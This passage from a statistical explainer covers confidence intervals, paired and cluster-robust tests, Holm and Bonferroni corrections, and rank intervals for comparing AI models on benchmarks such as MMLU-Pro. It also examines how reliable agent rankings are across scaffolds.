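Var(g_c) = τ_A² + τ_B² − 2τ_AB

Here τ_A² and τ_B² are the variances of the two AI models' solve rates between clusters, and τ_AB is the covariance of those rates. If every cluster is exactly as much harder for A as it is for B, the gap is constant and clustering adds nothing to the error bar on the difference. If the gap varies, the standard error must include that variation. Miller's paired cluster-robust formula does so by adding up the differences within each cluster:

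SE_paired,cluster = (1/n) √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) ]² )

Suppose the 1,000 items in the example come from 100 templates with ten variants each. Model A leads by 18 points on half of the templates and trails by 12 on the other half, so its average lead is still 3 points. The lead has a standard deviation of 15 points across templates, and the intraclass correlation of the differences is 0.15²/0.169 = 0.13. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.13 = 2.2, which raises the paired standard error from 1.30 to 1.93 points. The 3-point lead is then only 1.6 standard errors.

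If each AI model's own scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the four possible standard errors for the same gap are:

| | Items treated as independent | Clustered by template |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.08 points | 3.99 points |
| Paired | 1.30 points | 1.93 points |

Pairing the results but ignoring the templates makes the interval too narrow. If an evaluator accounts for the templates but not the pairing, the interval is twice as wide as necessary. To detect a true 3-point gap 80% of the time, an evaluator would need about 1,475 independent items, or about 3,240 items from 324 templates.

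Published averages do not allow a paired analysis. *evalci* tests the gaps between nine AI models with MMLU accuracies from 69.4% to 89.9%, for which only the averages are public. It treats its count of non-significant gaps between neighbouring models as an upper bound, because a paired test would be more powerful. That is right if the questions are independent. But Kotawala found a median design effect of 1.88 for score differences when MMLU-Pro questions are grouped by subject. A design effect of that size would cancel the gain from pairing unless the correlation between the models' scores were above 0.47.

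### A bivariate probit for two AI models

Bowyer and colleagues used a bivariate probit to compare two AI models on small benchmarks. Each question has two latent variables, one for each AI model:

(z_Ai, z_Bi) ~ N( (μ_A, μ_B), R ), with μ_A = Φ⁻¹(p_A) and μ_B = Φ⁻¹(p_B)

R contains the latent correlation r between the two AI models, which does not affect their accuracies p_A and p_B. In the simulation, both accuracies were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The distribution of r favoured positive values, since the same questions are usually hard for both models. It had a mean of 1/3 and a 19% probability of a negative value.

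With the questions as independent subjects, there is only one correlation to estimate. The likelihood depends on the data only through four counts: questions that both AI models solve, that only A solves, that only B solves and that neither solves. The probability that both fail comes from the bivariate normal distribution function,

q_00 = Φ_2(−μ_A, −μ_B; r)

and subtraction gives the others. For example, the probability that only A solves a question is 1 − p_B − q_00.

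Bowyer and colleagues fitted the model with the importance sampling they used for clustered questions, this time with 10,000 prior draws of p_A, p_B and r. The resampled values of p_A − p_B give the interval, and the share above zero is the posterior probability that A is better.

The three parameters can reproduce any table in which all four results have positive probability, so assuming normal latent variables does not restrict the fit, and the prior matters more. The numerical method also suits only small benchmarks. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, r is about 0.83, and a rough calculation suggests that only about one of the 10,000 draws would be close enough to the data to receive substantial weight.

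In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, all the non-Bayesian intervals, including the paired normal interval, had far too little coverage in small samples, while the probit interval's coverage stayed close to its target. As in their clustered experiment, the probit method had an advantage because it used the same model and priors that generated the data. When they generated accuracies from other distributions, the probit interval's coverage still approached the target at least as quickly as the paired normal interval's.

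With fixed accuracies, the probit and paired normal intervals had very similar coverage when the AI models were equally good, but the probit interval was more robust when they were not. Part of the reason is that two models sometimes get the same result on every question. Suppose model A solves everything model B solves plus another 5% of questions. On a set of 30 questions, there is a 21% chance that their results are identical, in which case the paired normal interval contains only zero. It then misses the true difference of 5 percentage points, whereas it would be correct if the models were equally good.

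The bivariate probit treats questions as independent, so it does not account for templates that favour one AI model. For a large benchmark with many clusters, the paired cluster-robust interval is simpler and does account for them.

### Six AI models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes applied paired tests and mixed models to six open-weight AI models with about 7 billion parameters each. The AI models answered the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects, and their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%.

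Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, whether or not the tests were paired. Pairing had a modest effect because the models' scores were only moderately correlated. The published standard errors imply correlations from about 0.26 (Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1) to about 0.50 (Yi-6B and its chat version). The paired standard error was 1.40 points for the first pair and 1.13 for the second.

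In a linear mixed model, the standard error of the difference between two AI models is √(2σ_e²/n), where σ_e² is the residual variance. Adding an item effect to the subject effect lowered the residual variance from 0.183 to 0.127, which reduced the standard error from 1.57 to 1.30 points. The subject effect alone contributes little because it is the same for every AI model and cancels in any comparison.

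The mixed model applies this one standard error to all 15 pairs. The standard error is therefore too large for the gap between Yi-6B and its chat version, and too small for the gap between Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1. The equation also has no model-by-subject effect, so it assumes that each gap is the same in every subject apart from chance variation.

### False positives among many pairs

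Testing 15 pairs at the 5% level gives 15 chances of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated 2,000 evaluations in which four equally good AI models answered the same 400 questions. In 19.2% of them, at least one of the six pairs differed significantly. Six independent tests would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time, but these tests are correlated because each AI model appears in three pairs.

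The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, and it reduced the false-positive rate to 4.2%. An overall test of whether any of the AI models differ had a false-positive rate of 5.2% when it accounted for shared questions. Holm's correction is never stricter than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest of 15 p-values with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

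In the paired tests, three of the five significant MMLU-Pro pairs remained significant under both the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat Yi-6B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 beat Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Mandujano Reyes reports only two significant pairs under the mixed model, because the comparison between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033. Holm's limit for the third-smallest p-value is 0.0038, so the mixed model with Holm's correction gives the same three pairs as the paired tests.

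That third result is still fragile. If the 14 subjects were a sample from a wider population and the differences had Kotawala's median intraclass correlation of 0.001, the design effect would be about 1.1. This would raise the paired p-value from about 0.003 to 0.004, and the pair would no longer pass Holm's test.

### From pairs to rank intervals

Significant pairs can also provide an interval for each AI model's rank. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of a pair resolved if the interval for their difference excludes zero. An AI model's best possible rank is one more than the number of AI models that significantly beat it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of AI models minus the number that it significantly beats. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) uses this counting rule with Holm-corrected paired tests and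 credits the intervals to Bitya Neuhof and Yuval Benjamini. Applying the rule to the three significant MMLU-Pro pairs gives:

| AI model | Accuracy | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | 1–4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% | 1–5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 1–6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 1–6 |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 2–6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 3–6 |

Nearly 1,500 questions are not enough to identify the best of these six AI models. Four of them are not significantly worse than any other model, so all four would be "tied leaders" as defined in *PerfArena* (2026), a ranking of AI models by the performance of their code.

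An evaluator who decides in advance to rank only one AI model needs to correct for fewer tests. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is in five comparisons. With Holm's correction for those five, it also beats Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which narrows its rank interval to 1–3. The narrower interval would be invalid if the evaluator chose Mistral-7B-v0.1 after seeing that it came first.

Comparing many models on a clustered benchmark requires separate corrections for multiple tests and for clustering. *PerfArena* applies both to its comparisons of 78 pairs of AI models. It resamples whole programming problems in its bootstrap, because results for the same problem in different programming languages are correlated, and then applies Holm's correction. One of its two competitions has only ten problems, which leaves the tests little power. *Rank Confidence Sequences* describes the Romano–Wolf method, which bootstraps the largest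 standardised difference among all pairs and so accounts for the correlation between tests. On a clustered benchmark, that bootstrap should also resample whole clusters.

A ranking can look stable even when AI models with neighbouring ranks are hard to tell apart. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, rankings from ten templates correlate at 0.96 with the ranking from all 100, although even 100 templates give only an imprecise estimate of a single model's accuracy. Template difficulty that the models share cancels out when they are ranked, and large gaps between strong and weak models keep the correlation high. The ten sampled templates are also among the 100, which raises the correlation further.

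### Ranking AI agents across scaffolds

An AI agent's score also depends on its scaffold, and some AI models work better with one scaffold than another. To measure how much this affects rankings, Hardy and colleagues fitted logit mixed models to 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks, covering 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. They counted different reasoning-effort settings as separate AI models, so the 54 are not all independent subjects.

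Their measure of reliability is the share of variance in average performance that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For AI models tested on n tasks with each of S scaffolds, it is

reliability = σ_M² / [ σ_M² + σ_IM²/n + σ_MS²/S + σ_e²/(nS) ]

σ_M² is the variance between AI models, σ_IM² the variance of task-by-model effects, σ_MS² the variance of scaffold-by-model effects, and σ_e² the remaining variance of π²/3 on the logit scale. Overall task difficulty and overall scaffold quality do not appear, because they affect every AI model equally and cancel in a ranking. The scaffold-by-model effect does not cancel, and adding tasks does not reduce it.

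If the first three variances are all 1, the reliability with 50 tasks and two scaffolds is 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, whereas testing the same 50 tasks with four scaffolds would raise it to 0.78.

The reliability is much higher if the evaluator wants to rank complete systems, each consisting of one AI model and one scaffold. Differences between scaffolds then count as real differences between systems. Hardy and colleagues' estimates are:

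| Benchmark | Scaffolds | Complete systems | Underlying AI models | AI models with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
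| GAIA | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for AI models by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. These leaderboards are therefore much better evidence about which system to use than about which AI model is best in general.

The estimates for AI models are imprecise because each benchmark has so few scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same AI models on the same tasks. The estimate was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95). The high reliabilities for complete systems mostly do not depend on the prior. The paper's maximum-likelihood variances, which use no prior, imply reliabilities of about 0.98 for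 GAIA and 0.94 for Online-Mind2Web, but only 0.82 for AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks.

The equations include no term for repositories or other groups of tasks within a benchmark. If some systems do especially well on particular repositories, the system reliabilities are too high when applied to new repositories.

Spreading a fixed number of tasks over several benchmarks ranks AI models across different kinds of agent work more reliably than adding tasks to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that the reliability of such a ranking would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark did, so this projection depends heavily on it.

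AI judges create a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges, not items, reduces the variance that arises when a judge favours particular AI systems. It also reports the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluation can detect. This is useful alongside reliability, because reliability falls when the AI models are close in ability, even if the benchmark measures each of them just as well.

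### The choice of scale

Hardy and colleagues checked the effect of the link function by refitting their equations without one, as linear mixed models. Rankings appeared more reliable with the logit link, especially on benchmarks where many AI models scored very low. On SciCode, where every AI model solved less than 10% of the tasks, differences between AI models made up about 6% of the variance with the logit link and 1% without it. The residual made up about 11% with the link and 55% without it.

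As with Messing's safety data, the logit link magnifies differences near the ends of the scale. The logit results can therefore show whether AI models differ in their odds of success, but the linear results are more relevant to a gap in percentage points. The check did not include a probit link, so it can't help in choosing between logit and probit.

Hardy and colleagues also used the linear fits to estimate the reliability of the scores themselves. The scores were less reliable than the rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several, because overall task difficulty and scaffold quality cancel in rankings but not in scores. Even a reliable ranking is therefore not enough to determine whether an AI model exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 80% of tasks solved.
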